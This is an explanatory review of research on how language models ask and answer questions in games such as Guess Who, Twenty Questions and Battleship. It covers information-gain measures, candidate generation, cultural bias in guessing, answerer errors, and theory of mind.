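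A more direct way to test tracking is to do it for the model and measure how much its play improves. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) does this with the world's 40 most populous cities (5.32 bits of uncertainty) and a limit of 30 questions. One small Qwen model answered the questions, and another copy of it crossed out cities after each answer. The questioner saw the remaining cities in one condition and only the conversation in the other.

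| Questioner | Hidden reasoning | Won, remaining cities shown | Won, conversation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 100% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 77% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 100% | 93% |

When the Qwen models couldn't see the cities, they nearly always lost unless they could reason before asking. Reasoning made up for most of the missing information, but the models took more turns. The larger one needed 14.9 turns, compared with 7.1 when it could see the cities. The simplest explanation is that the models used their hidden reasoning to work out what the earlier answers implied.

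Tracking does not explain the whole gap, because the questioner in the second condition lacked the original list of cities as well as the crossings-out. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B gathered an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits in that condition, enough to leave only one or two of the 40 cities, but won only 8 percent of its games. Without the list, it could not work out how few cities were left. It was also instructed to avoid questions that revealed the target, even though the game ended only when it named the city. The experiment lacks the condition that Grand and colleagues used in Guess Who, in which the questioner has a complete list with nothing crossed out.

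Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the two reasoning models considered before choosing one. When the models could see the remaining cities, they picked the best of these questions on only 26 to 36 percent of turns. This figure understates how well they chose, because the measure scored each question by the answer it would actually have received. A guess that happened to name the right city would count as the best question, even if its expected gain was low. The larger model's best options averaged 1.40 bits by this measure, more than the maximum expected gain of a yes-or-no question, which is 1 bit.

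### Newer models and longer lists

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tests six models released in 2026 on a harder version of the game. The questioner reads the opening paragraphs of between 4 and 1,024 Wikipedia articles and must identify one of them. It gets exactly as many questions as it would need if each one halved the remaining candidates, from two for 4 articles to ten for 1,024. A second copy of the same model answers, seeing only the target article and the current question. As in the 100-character Guess Who, nobody crosses out eliminated candidates for the questioner.

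| Model | Games won (of 68) | "Yes" answers to first question |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 56 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 41% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 22% |

The five leading models together won 95 percent of their games with 4 articles and 55 percent with 1,024, where a random guess would succeed about once in a thousand games. Each doubling of the list multiplied their win rate by about 0.93. The models asked more questions as the list grew, which created more chances for error, but the questions did not become noticeably worse.

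Potash estimates the information in the first question from the share of "yes" answers. The estimate is between 0.93 and 1 bit for the five leading models and 0.76 for Claude Opus 5. It is rough, because questions that are lopsided in opposite directions can average out to 50 percent and wrong answers distort the share. The distortion was severe for Claude Opus 5, where 32 of the 34 answers that three judging models all considered wrong were "no". Much of its low score therefore comes from the copy of the model that answered the questions.

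GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the two models with the most balanced answers, were also the only ones that regularly asked where the subject's name fell in the alphabet. GPT-5.6 Sol opened one game with 1,024 articles by asking whether the name began with a numeral or a letter from A to G. O'Neill recommends this trick for the board game, but Potash had not suggested it. In games with at least 64 articles, such questions made up about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's questions and a fifth of Kimi K3's. Three of the other models never used the trick.

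The judging models also helped trace where each lost game first went wrong. The five leading models lost 84 games in total. In 30 of these, the answerer had given a wrong answer. In 52, every answer was right, but the questions had never separated the target from the article that the model named. In the other two, the model named an article that the answers it had received had already ruled out. These models almost never made that mistake, unlike GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout in Guess Who.

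Some of the 52 losses may still have happened because the questioner lost track of which articles remained. Its next question may then have divided the wrong group and left the real contenders together. Other losses were probably close to unavoidable, since with no spare question, any uneven split can leave more than one article at the end. In one game, Claude Opus 5 cut 16 articles to 9, then 5, 3 and 2, with every answer correct, but guessed wrong between the last two.

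Potash used a single set of articles for each list length and at most eight games per model on each set, so the order of the top five models means little. Claude Opus 5's last place is statistically clear, but it applies only to this task, in which the same model both asks and answers. Opus 5 ranked above several of the other models on a general index of model ability.

### Wording a question for someone who cannot see the list

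A model can choose a question that splits the candidates evenly without any second-order beliefs, but it may need them to word the question, because the answerer may not know which candidates are on the list.

In the pilot games that Potash played with Claude Opus 5 before the main experiment, the questioner once asked, "Is the subject primarily associated with Spain rather than Italy?" It mentioned Italy only because another article on the list was about something Italian. The answerer, which had never seen that article, said no, although its own article was about a Spanish company. Potash calls this a theory-of-mind lapse because the questioner based its wording on a view of the candidates that the answerer did not share.

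The label is fair, but the answerer was partly to blame. Potash points out that anyone who had read just the Spanish article could have answered correctly, so the question would have worked with a more sensible answerer.

The result of another pilot game depended on how the questioner could expect the answerer to use its article. The target, one of 32, was again a Spanish media company. The questioner split the list exactly in half with each of its five questions, but when it asked whether the subject was associated with a country in Europe, the answerer said no. The answerer's instructions at that stage told it to rely only on the article, which did not mention that Spain is in Europe. The questioner could not have noticed this, and it ended with the one article that fitted all five answers, *Sea Shepherd II*.

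Potash fixed both problems in the prompts. The answerer could now use general knowledge, and the questioner received the answerer's rules word for word, along with a ban on contrasts such as "Spain rather than Italy". None of 12 questions sampled afterwards contained such a contrast. The changes made the game fairer, but they also removed most of the need to work out what the answerer could understand, because a questioner that obeys the ban will word its questions suitably even if it doesn't track what the answerer knows.

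## Why is Twenty Questions harder when nothing is listed?

Without a list, the questioner has to come up with possible items before it can tell whether a question divides them well. Language models tend to generate the same familiar items repeatedly, including some that earlier answers have ruled out, so they can ask sensible questions about the wrong items.

Even a one-word hint about the hidden object's topic helps considerably. In the Twenty Questions task of *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, every object is an animal, a fruit, a landmark, a sport or a kind of weather. The experimenters told the questioner the topic in some games and withheld it in others, and the four small models tested did much worse without it. The drop was smaller for animals, because most of the models opened with a question like "Is the object a living thing?", and the answer gave them much of the same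 information as the hint.

### An animal that never enters the list

Suppose Ben is thinking of an octopus and a model is asking the questions. Before its first question, the model generates eight animals: lion, elephant, horse, dog, eagle, penguin, shark and salmon.

| Question | Ben's answer | Animals left on the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | no | eagle, penguin, shark, salmon |
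| Is it a bird? | no | shark, salmon |
| Is it bigger than a person? | no | salmon |
| Is it a salmon? | no | none |

Ben has answered truthfully, and each of the first three questions split the list exactly in half. By the model's calculation, it gained a full bit every time, but after four questions it has no candidates left.

The model now needs more animals. Since it was just considering a shark and a salmon, it may well generate trout, cod, tuna and goldfish, although none of Ben's answers showed that the animal was a fish. It could then use several turns to ask about fresh water, size and colour. A much better question would be "Does it have a backbone?" But every animal on both lists has one, so the model would calculate that it could learn nothing from the answer.

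Twenty Questions is harder when nothing is listed because the questioner has to generate the possible answers itself. If it never generates the right one, it cannot find it, however well its questions divide the others. In Guess Who, the right face is on the player's board from the start, so a poor question only slows the player down.

### What has changed since the Entity-Deduction Arena

Apple's Entity-Deduction Arena (2023) introduced a design that later studies of the open game reused. One model knows the item and answers yes, no or maybe, while another sees only the conversation and asks the questions. The arena's scores are for 2023 models and are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since changed what they measure and how they help the questioner.

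One of the arena's measures was the number of "yes" answers. *The World According to LLMs* (Lalai, Shah and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game but dropped this measure as unreliable. Celebrities and landmarks may get more "yes" answers simply because more questions apply to them.

Win rates and game lengths are more reliable, but they give little information about lost games, which always end at the question limit. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored every question by how much information its answer gave. In each condition, the questioner played one game for each of 858 hidden everyday objects, with up to 50 questions per game. It could ask questions in any form, such as "What material is it made of?", but a checking model rejected questions like "What is the object?"

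### Measuring information without candidates

The usual information-gain formula needs a candidate set, which this game doesn't have. The first of Hutson and colleagues' two measures, called Bayesian, tracks the object's likely properties instead. After each turn, a separate language model, the Interpreter, reads the question and answer and lists the properties they suggest, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". It gives each a score $r$ between −1 and 1. A negative score for "plastic" becomes a positive score for "not plastic".

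A program multiplies the weight of a property already on its list by $e^r$, and adds a new property with weight $e^r$. It then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. If $b_t(c)$ is the weight of property $c$ before the answer and $b_{t+1}(c)$ its weight afterwards, the information gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \sum_c b_{t+1}(c)\,\log\frac{b_{t+1}(c)}{\max\bigl(b_t(c),\,10^{-12}\bigr)}.$$

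This sum measures how much the answer changed the weights. The tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero when a property is new.

The second measure uses ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts such as "a knife is sharp". A program finds the database entries closest in meaning to the answer and keeps only the objects that match at least one of them. The gain depends on how much the set of objects shrinks.

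Games with more informative questions were shorter. A one standard deviation increase in the Bayesian measure was associated with a 43 percent reduction in expected game length, compared with 19 percent for the ConceptNet measure. These are correlations, and an easily described object could lead to both revealing answers and a short game.

The Bayesian measure also relies heavily on the Interpreter, which determines what an answer implies and how strongly. If it misinterprets an answer, the weights will be wrong. Hutson and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the measure doesn't show whether the questioner itself holds or updates beliefs. The weights describe the hidden object, so they provide no evidence about whether the questioner represents what the answerer knows.

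Another problem is that the formula gives far more credit for new properties than for evidence about old ones. Suppose the weight is split evenly between "metal" and "kitchen appliance". If the next answer supports "metal" with a score of 0.9, its weight rises to 71 percent, and the gain is 0.09 (using natural logarithms). If the answer instead introduces "sharp" with the same score, "sharp" also ends up with 71 percent of the weight, but the gain is about 19, because the formula treats the earlier weight of "sharp" as one in a trillion. As published, the measure mostly reflects how much new subject matter an answer introduces, which may have little to do with how much uncertainty it removes.

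### Sticking to one category

Asking about new topics seems to help, because models often get stuck on one. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that was the questioner in most of the *GuessingGame* experiments, would ask whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Hutson and colleagues tried restricting its questions in several ways.

| Questions allowed | Games won | Average questions in games won |
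|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no only | 32.1% | 25.0 |
| Any form | 39.4% | 23.3 |
| Any form, but never the same type twice in a row | 80.0% | 12.6 |
| Open questions only, until a final guess | 97.4% | 8.3 |

The question types were physical attributes, function, location, category and direct guesses. Forbidding the model to repeat a type doubled its win rate without giving it any new information about objects. It must therefore already have had enough information to identify many of the objects it had missed, and it lost those games because it kept asking the same type of question.

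The result for open questions is less relevant to Twenty Questions, because a reply such as "It's shiny and metallic" can rule out much more than a "yes". But only 5.9 percent of Llama's questions were open when it could choose the type.

Direct guesses made up another 21.7 percent of its questions. Most came late in the game, when a guess can be a good use of a turn. With 858 possible objects, an early guess is even less useful than it was with 100 characters in Guess Who.

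For comparison, two volunteers who had never played before won 88.8 percent of their 80 games.

### Generating possible answers first

A questioner could avoid some of these problems by writing down possible answers and checking how each question would divide them. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, tested this approach with 15 hidden animals and ten questions per game. They didn't give the questioner a list, so it could guess any animal, and they compared four ways of choosing a question:

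- **Direct:** the model writes one question and asks it.
- **Own judgement:** the model writes five questions and picks the one it considers best.
- **Equal counting:** the model writes five questions and 20 animals that fit the answers so far. It then answers each question for each animal, and a program picks the question that divides the animals most evenly.
- **Weighted counting:** the same, except that an animal counts for more if the model considers it more probable.

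After each answer, the model named ten animals and ranked them by likelihood. It scored ten points if the hidden animal was first and none if the animal was missing from the list.

Equal counting did best by a clear margin when GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, asked the questions. Relying on the model's own judgement worked less well, even though both methods started with five questions written from the same prompt. This shows that the model could produce useful questions but was poor at recognising the best one. Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that a model can more easily name animals that fit the answers than find a question that separates those animals without seeing them listed. They suggest that training data may contain relatively few clarifying questions. Equal counting had a much smaller advantage with the more capable GPT-4o-mini.

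Weighting animals by the model's probabilities did much worse than counting them equally. The probabilities favoured certain animals, which then had too much influence over the choice of question.

Equal counting could also have failed if the 20 animals were a poor sample. To check, Kobalczyk and colleagues compiled a separate list of 500 animals and tracked how many remained over the first six questions of each game. Equal counting left fewer animals than the other methods, so 20 animals were a good enough sample in this category. Asking for a "diverse and representative" set helped most when the sample was small. It raised the average information score of a fixed set of questions from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30.

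### Checking the candidates

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. Its method also begins by generating candidates. The model then checks each one against every earlier answer, discards those that don't fit, and treats the rest as equally likely. Next it proposes several questions, and a program asks the one with the highest expected information gain.

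The calculation also accounts for questions that would be hard to answer even if the item were known. In the formula for Guess Who, Ben had the same chance of error on every question, so subtracting his uncertainty never changed which question was best, but here the uncertainty varies between questions. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. The question looks informative because the answer is hard to predict, but the expected gain is close to zero because the answer would be almost as hard to predict for someone who knew that the celebrity was Barack Obama.

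The table shows GPT-4o's success rates after 20 questions.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Wrote out its reasoning, then asked | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Split checked candidates evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Full BED-LLM method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM, model picks the question | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM, candidates unchecked | 25% | 52% | 19% |

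Asking directly is essentially the method of the Entity-Deduction Arena, and the full method beat it in every category for all six models tested.

On animals, GPT-4o did worse with an unchecked list of candidates than when it simply asked questions (25 percent versus 45 percent). Unchecked lists led to worse results in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and category. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o regularly generated items that contradicted earlier answers, and did so more often as the conversation grew. A program working from such a list uses questions to separate items that have already been ruled out. The final guess may also have been worse, since it depended on the same model's candidates.

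The models also settled on a few possibilities too early, which makes premature guesses more likely. BED-LLM guesses an item only when a single candidate remains after the checks. If that guess is wrong, the "no" counts as one of the 20 answers, and the model has to generate new candidates consistent with that answer.

All six models date from 2024, so newer ones may need less help. The experiment still shows that a model can fail to check an item against the answers unless a program makes it do so, even when it has learned about the item and is able to check it.

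### Training a model to ask better questions

Generating and checking candidates on every turn is slow. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* moves most of this work into training. The researchers trained a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, to reason about the conversation and then ask a question. The reward was the question's expected information gain over a fixed list of 200 animals, calculated using GPT-5's estimates of how each animal would be described. The model didn't need the list after training.

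In test games, the trained model found 43.3 percent of the hidden animals, none of which had been a target in training, and 40.7 percent of the hidden plants. It beat the untrained model in all four categories tested, which also included celebrities and countries. Letting the untrained model reason before asking lowered its success rate in every category, and reasoning helped only after training had rewarded the questions it led to.

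The trained model also beat BED-LLM in most categories and took an average of 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM. BED-LLM helped Gemma only modestly, whereas Choudhury and colleagues had found that it raised the success rate of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 8 to 63 percent on animals. The two papers used different models and versions of the game, so it is unclear why the benefit was so much smaller for Gemma.

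Training on a list doesn't remove the problem of missing candidates. The researchers trained one version of the model on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, then told both only that the hidden item was an animal. The varied-animal version found 41.3 percent of the targets and the mammals-only version found 16.7 percent. On a list of mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earns no reward because the answer rules nothing out. The mammals-only version did worse than the untrained model on animals that weren't mammals. It was also worse at finding mammals than the varied-animal version, possibly because it had learned fewer distinguishing features.

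### Planning more than one question ahead

The success rates above come from a version rewarded only for its next question. Planning further ahead can help in the open game because there isn't always a question in ordinary language that splits the candidates evenly. A question may also divide the candidates well but leave a group that is hard to divide again.

In one experiment, GPT-5 proposed four possible questions at many points in an animal guessing game, then simulated what followed each one. Early in the game, the question with the highest immediate gain was also the best over the next several questions only about 20 to 40 percent of the time. This rose to between 60 and 70 percent later in the game. Choosing the first question for its value over three turns left about 18 possible animals after those turns, compared with about 20 when the choice considered only the next answer.

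Over three questions, a model that was also rewarded for its second question gained only about 0.017 more bits of information per question than the one-step version. Most of the improvement over direct prompting therefore came from learning to ask a better next question rather than from longer plans.

### Favouring familiar and Western items

Lalai and colleagues tested whether a hidden item's country of origin affects a model's chance of finding it. They collected well-known people and things from around the world, including foods, landmarks and animals, and had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B try to identify them.

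The models were substantially better at finding items from the Global North than from the Global South, and from the West than from the East. For example, Gemini identified the Eiffel Tower and LeBron James but struggled with the Taj Mahal and Jack Ma, the Chinese co-founder of Alibaba. Fame explained only part of the gap, as success was only mildly related to an item's Wikipedia page views and to how often its name appeared in a large collection of training text. Playing in Hindi, Mandarin or one of five other languages made little difference.

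In a separate test with 1,200 items spread evenly over six continents, the models identified only 9 to 13 percent of the things and 25 to 36 percent of the people within 20 questions. With a limit of 150 turns, they identified 43 to 45 percent of the things and 67 to 85 percent of the people. The models must have known many of the items they missed in the shorter game but needed more turns to identify them.

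Biased candidate generation could explain both findings. If a model generates the Eiffel Tower long before the Taj Mahal, its early questions will better separate the Eiffel Tower from other landmarks. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the models never had to list their candidates. Wrong answers may also have contributed, since a second copy of the same model answered the questions and may have made more mistakes about items from countries it knew less about. Lalai and colleagues used the same model in both roles to avoid mismatched knowledge, and all their items have Wikipedia articles, but neither precaution guarantees correct answers.

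### Supplying a list after all

A player can avoid the problem by bringing a list to the game. In 2024 the data-science platform Kaggle held a Twenty Questions contest in which entrants built programs that could ask or answer questions about a secret keyword. One participant's account, *A Kaggle Competition Approach with Large Language Models*, describes an entry that used only prompting. According to the same account, most of the leading entries combined language models with other techniques, including methods based on single words.

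A good result in such a contest may be weak evidence of how well a language model reasons about objects. A program with a large enough dictionary could find the keyword by asking the alphabetical questions O'Neill recommends for Guess Who, without knowing what any of the words meant.

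## Do models answer with the questioner's knowledge in view?

Models answer well when they only need to look at the hidden item, and less well when the answer depends on what the questioner has already seen or said. People do about equally well on both kinds of question. Most of the evidence comes from the part of Grand and colleagues' Battleship study that tested answering, and the models' gap may be partly due to what they were given to read.

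### Five kinds of question

The Battleship question "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" shows why answering can test theory of mind. Suppose the red ship covers two tiles and the green ship five. The right answer is no if the players have just been discussing the red ship and yes if they have been discussing the green one, even though the board is the same.

Grand and colleagues collected 931 questions that people had asked while playing and sorted them by what the Spotter needs in order to answer.

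| Kind of question | What the Spotter needs | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | the true board | "Does E7 have a part of a ship?" | 58.6% |
| Discourse-dependent | the earlier questions and answers | "is it in either row c or e?" | 22.8% |
| State-dependent | what the Captain has uncovered so far | "any parts of an undiscovered boat in Row e?" | 22.0% |
| Vague | a boundary for a loose word | "Is red close to green?" | 5.3% |
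| Ambiguous | a choice between definite readings | "is one on f after 5 or on g?" | 4.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a question can have several labels. Any question with at least one of the last four labels counts as complex.

Discourse-dependent and state-dependent questions come closest to testing theory of mind, because the Spotter has to consider what the Captain has heard or seen. Vague and ambiguous questions require the Spotter to guess what the Captain means. The researchers left out questions with no yes-or-no answer, such as "where are the ships?", and questions whose correct answer the annotators disagreed on, so the remaining questions probably make human players look clearer than they are.

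### People and models on the same questions

In this test, called SpotterQA, 15 models answered the questions that people had asked. Each model received the full board and the Captain's partly uncovered board as grids of numbers. Depending on the condition, it answered directly, reasoned first, wrote a short program that computed the answer, or both reasoned and wrote a program.

The human Spotters answered 92.5 percent of the questions correctly. When the models answered directly, GPT-4o-mini got 52.5 percent, barely better than chance, and OpenAI's o3 got 92.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 23.1 percent, mainly because about 70 percent of its replies broke the required format. Claude Opus 4 got the highest score in any condition, 94.4 percent, when it reasoned and then wrote a program.

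The scores for each type of question show a difference between the best models and people, although the overall scores suggest that the models had caught up.

| Spotter | Method | All | Simple | Discourse-dependent | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 92.5% | 92.8% | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | direct | 62.2% | 68.0% | 50.7% | 51.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | reasoning and program | 78.4% | 86.4% | 62.0% | 66.3% |
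| GPT-4o | direct | 67.7% | 72.8% | 59.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | reasoning and program | 88.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | direct | 86.8% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | reasoning and program | 94.4% | 97.7% | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 | direct | 92.4% | 97.0% | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 | reasoning and program | 94.0% | 98.0% | 87.8% | 88.3% |

People answered 92.8 percent of simple questions correctly. They did slightly better on questions that depended on the conversation or the Captain's view, but worse on vague questions (81.6 percent) and ambiguous ones (86.5 percent), which lowered their accuracy on complex questions as a whole to 91.9 percent. GPT-5 matched people's overall accuracy, with fewer mistakes in reading the board and more in handling context.

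The paper's text gives o3's 87.4 percent as the best model result on complex questions, but its full table includes higher ones. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 90.0 percent when it wrote programs without reasoning first. That is about seven questions out of 385 below the human score, a difference that could be due to chance. It was further behind humans on discourse-dependent questions, scoring 90.6 percent against their 96.2. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

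### Did the models see the conversation?

The low scores on context-dependent questions are hard to interpret because it is unclear how much context the models had. Grand and colleagues describe each test item as including the history of the game. But the prompt template printed in the paper contains only the rules, the two boards, the instructions and the current question, with no place for earlier questions and answers.

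If that template is complete, a model asked "is it in either row c or e?" had to guess what "it" was, while the human Spotter had read the whole exchange. Some state-dependent questions would have been just as hard. To answer "Are any ships touching where I just fired?", a Spotter has to know which shot came last, but the Captain's board shows which tiles have been uncovered and not the order. A model could then fail these questions even if it could follow a conversation perfectly well.

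A fairer comparison would test each model with and without the full conversation. A model that uses the conversation should do much better with it, but only on questions that depend on the conversation.

### Answering by program

About half of GPT-4o's mistakes when it answered directly were on simple questions, which require an accurate reading of a grid of 64 numbers but no insight into the Captain. A program can read the grid well. Instead of answering directly, the model can write a Python function that takes both boards and returns yes or no, and a computer runs it. The model still has to decide what the question means, but it no longer has to find and count the tiles itself.

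The program for "is one on f after 5 or on g?" shows how this works. The model took the question to be about tiles F6 to F8 and the whole of row G. Call this area $A$. Let $T(u)$ be the number for tile $u$ on the true board, where water is 0 and ships have positive numbers, and let $P(u)$ be its number on the Captain's board, where a tile that is still hidden is −1. The program answers yes if

$$\text{there is a tile } u \in A \text{ with } T(u) > 0 \text{ and } P(u) = -1.$$

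Suppose the only ship in the area lies on G2, G3 and G4.

| What the Captain has uncovered | Hidden ship tiles in the area | Program's answer | Answer from the true board alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of the ship | 3 | yes | yes |
| G2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| G2, G3 and G4 | 0 | no | yes |

In the last row, a Spotter who looked only at the true board would send the Captain to search an area with nothing left to find. The program avoids this by keeping what is on the board separate from what the Captain has seen.

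The program did not have to work out the Captain's view, though, because the second board supplied it. That board also leaves out part of what the Captain knows. If the Spotter has said that row G contains a ship, the Captain knows this, but the board still marks each tile in row G as hidden until someone fires at it.

The program also had to use a single reading of the question. The Captain may have wanted to know only about G6 to G8, the part of row G that lines up with F6 to F8. In that case, the answer would be no in every row of the table, because the ship is on G2 to G4. Running the code cannot show which reading the Captain meant.

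### What the programs improved

On average across the 15 models, writing a program raised accuracy by 13.2 points, and reasoning first and then writing one raised it by 14.7. Reasoning without a program added only about 6 points.

With reasoning and a program, average accuracy rose more on simple questions (from 74.8 to 91.0 percent) than on complex ones (from 64.4 to 76.8 percent), so the gap between them widened from about 10 points to 14. Complex questions also involve reading the board, so better reading could account for much of their improvement too.

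The instructions may also have contributed to the improvement, but they were probably not the main reason. Models asked to write a program were told that the answer may depend on what the Captain has already uncovered, and were advised to compare the two boards. The prompt for direct answers contained no such advice. If the advice had been the main reason for the improvement, state-dependent questions should have gained the most, but their average rose from 63.6 to 76.5 percent, a smaller gain than for simple questions. The programs seem mainly to have improved the models' grasp of the board, with little sign that they improved the models' understanding of the questioner.

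A program can also give an exact answer to the wrong question. The program printed for "any parts of an undiscovered boat in Row e?" compares the two boards correctly but searches column 5. The one for "is it in either row c or e?" checks whether any horizontal ship is still partly hidden, which was the Captain's previous question, and doesn't check either row. The paper may have printed these programs beside the wrong questions. If it did not, the models wrote the code well but misunderstood the questions.

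To answer a vague question, a program has to replace the loose word with a rule. The program for "Is red close to green?" counts the ships as close only if they occupy tiles that share a side. The human Spotter answered no, but all the annotators thought the answer was yes, so even people who could see the whole board disagreed about what the Captain meant.

### When people reason about each other

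Human players sometimes did much more than work out what "it" referred to. Instead of asking a question, one Captain wrote "upper yes, lower no", apparently proposing a code in which "yes" meant the upper part of the board and "no" the lower part. The Spotter had to recognise this to give a useful reply.

In another game the Captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical. It was not, but the Spotter said yes, and the Captain's next shot, at B6, hit the green ship. Grand and colleagues call this benevolent lying. If the false answer was deliberate, the Spotter must have predicted what the Captain would conclude from it and where the Captain would then fire, which would be a clear case of using a second-order belief. But this is a single exchange, and the Spotter may have misread the board and been lucky.

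In a third example, the Captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6", was told yes, and fired at one tile after another in that area without a hit. The Captain's next question was "you lied.... Is it on row b?" The players swapped roles for the following game, and the accused player used a question to reply that "Nobody lied" and that A2 is on or before C6 or D6. This player had apparently counted the tiles in reading order, from the top row down, while the Captain had meant the left-hand part of rows C and D.

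The researchers call this epistemic vigilance, which means monitoring whether other people's information is reliable. The Captain suspected that the partner intended to deceive them. The partner recognized this false belief and tried to correct it in the next game.

The study did not test models on either behaviour, and Grand and colleagues say they did not explicitly model such exchanges. SpotterQA presents each question separately, so a model cannot lose or regain trust in a partner. Its scoring would also penalise a helpful lie, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the annotators' answer. The program printed for the question about the orange ship checks whether all the ship's tiles are in one column and returns no, which is the correct answer.

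To help as the lying Spotter may have, an answerer has to guess why someone is asking. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) includes a small exploratory study of such guesses outside games. Thirty-five people read short scenarios that ended in a question, and each suggested three goals the questioner might have. A language model also suggested goals, but it was less likely than people to suggest social ones, such as getting something for a friend, and more likely to suggest specific preferences, such as dietary restrictions. These differences could make a model's answers less helpful, but comparing the goals doesn't show whether they do.

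Robert Hawkins, a Stanford University linguist who was not involved in the Battleship study, says in MIT News' *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026) that for AI agents "the hardest problems turn out to be social ones." One example he gives is keeping track of common ground, meaning what both sides take as established. The scores on context-dependent questions are consistent with this view, but the support is weaker because the models may not have seen the conversation.

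### Wrong facts that look like bad questions

A Battleship Spotter can find everything it needs to know about the ships on the board, but the answerer in Twenty Questions also needs general knowledge, which early language models often lacked. *Is It Smaller Than a Tennis Ball?* (De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) tested several models on questions from the game. Only the largest knew enough to play well, and it still had trouble with the shapes and sizes of objects. In *20Q*, a companion benchmark by De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues, accuracy depended on a model's size and on how often a topic appeared in its training data. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but missing knowledge is still a problem for any experiment in which a model supplies the answers.

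Suppose Ben is thinking of an octopus and Nora asks whether the animal has a backbone. Ben wrongly says yes. Nora rules out the octopus, asks sensible questions about fish and mammals, and runs out of turns. The experiment records a loss for the questioner, although her only mistake was believing him. If Ben correctly says after his wrong answer that the animal has eight arms, he may also seem to have switched secrets.

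*GameEval* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates some of the answerer's failures from the questioner's. In its cooperative guessing game, the answerer knows a word, must not say it, and ends the game when the questioner has guessed it. In a version where the answerer could also describe the word at the start, ChatGPT won 53 percent of its games. The questioner ran out of rounds in 15 percent, but the answerer said the forbidden word in 23 percent and ended the game too early in 8 percent. The answerer therefore caused about twice as many losses as the round limit did. However, only broken rules count as the answerer's failures, so a game in which a false answer misled the questioner would still count as running out of rounds.

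Experimenters can check the answers against human judgements, or replace the answerer and see whether the results change. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did both in *AFFORDANCE20Q*. In their game, the questioner asks about a hidden object's physical properties to work out which of eight listed uses it has. A small Qwen model answers using a prepared list of the object's properties, and its answers matched people's on 93.4 percent of 300 questions.

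When Jiang and colleagues replaced the answerer with GPT-5, the success rates of the six questioners they retested changed by at most 2.6 points, and their ranking stayed the same. The best of the 15 questioners tested had succeeded in only 45.9 percent of games, so bad answers were probably not the main reason for the low scores. Wrong answers did more damage in Potash's Wikipedia game. One likely reason is that it allowed no spare questions, while a questioner with 20 questions and eight options has spare questions to recover from a mistake.

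As in 2022, questions about size were the hardest. The Qwen model agreed with people on 98.0 percent of questions about material but only 84.8 percent of those about size. Most of its errors were on borderline comparisons, where deciding what the questioner would count as big may be harder than knowing how big the object is.

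## Do models adapt to a player who misleads or competes?

The wrong answers discussed so far were accidental, but a player can also mislead or compete on purpose by choosing an item that is hard to find, giving false answers, or listening for clues to someone else's secret. Models often notice what another player is doing but respond badly, although the best recent ones do much better in some tests.

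### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what another player will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to that player functional theory of mind. For example, if an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played Rock in every round, expecting another Rock is literal theory of mind, and playing Paper in response is functional. The race in two-player Guess Who calls for the functional kind, because knowing that the opponent is nearly finished only helps a player who then changes their move.

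Riemer and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another player will do. Testers assume that a person who can predict a move will also use the prediction, and they have carried this assumption over to models. Both abilities are defined by behaviour, so a model could have either one without explicitly representing what anyone believes.

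To test the assumption, the researchers had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. One prompt had the model choose its own move, and a separate prompt had it predict the partner's. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Perfect play against such a partner earns 1 point per round, and the average shortfall from perfect play is the regret:

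$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r_t^{*} - r_t\bigr),$$

where $r_t$ is the model's score in round $t$, $r_t^{*}$ is the score of the best possible player, and $T$ is the number of rounds. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

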